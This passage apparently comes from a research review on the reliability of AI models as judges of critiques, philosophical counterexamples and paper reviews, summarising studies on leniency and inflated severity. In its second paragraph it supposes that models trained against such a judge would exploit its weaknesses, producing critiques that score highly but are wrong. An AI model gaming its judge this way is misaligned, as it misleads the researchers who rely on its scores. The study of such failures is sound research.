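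*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides some evidence of this kind of generosity. Before any extra training, Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, was tested on critiques that an expert had scored at 0.1 or less. It gave at least 0.9 to 29% of those written by AI models and 10% of those written by people. Fluent writing may have raised its scores. But Cooper and colleagues had chosen some of the model-written critiques because AI judges disagreed about them or rated them highly, so these were probably harder to judge than a typical bad critique.

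After training on the expert ratings, the model gave none of the bad critiques such a high mark. It also closed about half its gap with a stronger model, Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement survived when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't simply memorised phrases. They would like to use such judges to train models to reason better, but they expect the models to find ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A critique from a model trained this way might therefore score highly and still be wrong.

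Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, found that a model was similarly generous towards counterexamples. They had Claude Opus 4.5 propose counterexamples to definitions of ordinary concepts, such as "a game is an activity done for fun", and repair the definitions in response. Five people trained in philosophy or linguistics then judged 60 of the counterexamples. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%.

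Everyone accepted the case of a stressed professional who doesn't enjoy playing poker, since poker is still a game. Opus also accepted children's make-believe as a game without fixed rules, and said that developmental psychologists and game theorists would agree. Four of the five people rejected it. (Under Cooper and colleagues' rubric, an appeal to authority adds nothing to a critique's strength.)

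Five people each judged 60 counterexamples, giving 300 comparisons between a person and Opus. When Opus accepted the counterexample, the person rejected it in 96 of 180 comparisons (53%). When Opus rejected it, the person accepted it in only 12 of 120 (10%). A critic who uses a model like this to screen counterexamples can therefore put more trust in its rejections than in its approvals. The people's verdicts are an imperfect standard, though, because they agreed with one another only modestly, and the majority verdict agreed with Opus about as well as any two people agreed with each other.

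Accepting bad counterexamples also creates needless work for the person who answers them. In a longer version of the game, in which three other models took turns for 50 rounds, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but Opus's ratings of their accuracy did not rise after the first few rounds. By the end, Opus judged only 9% of the counterexamples valid, so most of the repairs responded to problems that did not exist. An alignment plan revised after every AI-written objection could grow in the same way.

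The evidence closest to critiques of alignment plans comes from reviews of research papers. Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, tested four AI review systems on 48 papers about AI safety and alignment, half of them accepted by conferences. Jin compared each concern in the AI reviews with the human reviewers' concerns and with the final decision. On the rejected papers, two systems running on Claude Opus found 44% of the concerns that the human reviewers had raised, and a third system found 17%. The systems were much worse at identifying which concerns mattered. On accepted papers, most of them rated between 25% and 55% of their concerns as serious enough to justify rejection.

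None of those concerns should have been decisive by Jin's definition, because the conference accepted the papers. Conferences make mistakes, so a few of the AI systems' objections may have deserved more weight than they got. Many of the concerns that no human reviewer had raised also turned out to be legitimate. But some systems were about as severe on accepted papers as on rejected ones, which is hard to explain by a few bad decisions. These systems can find true objections but overrate what Cooper and colleagues' rubric calls centrality. An author can use such a review as a list of possible weaknesses, but should work out separately how each one, if real, would affect the paper's main claim.
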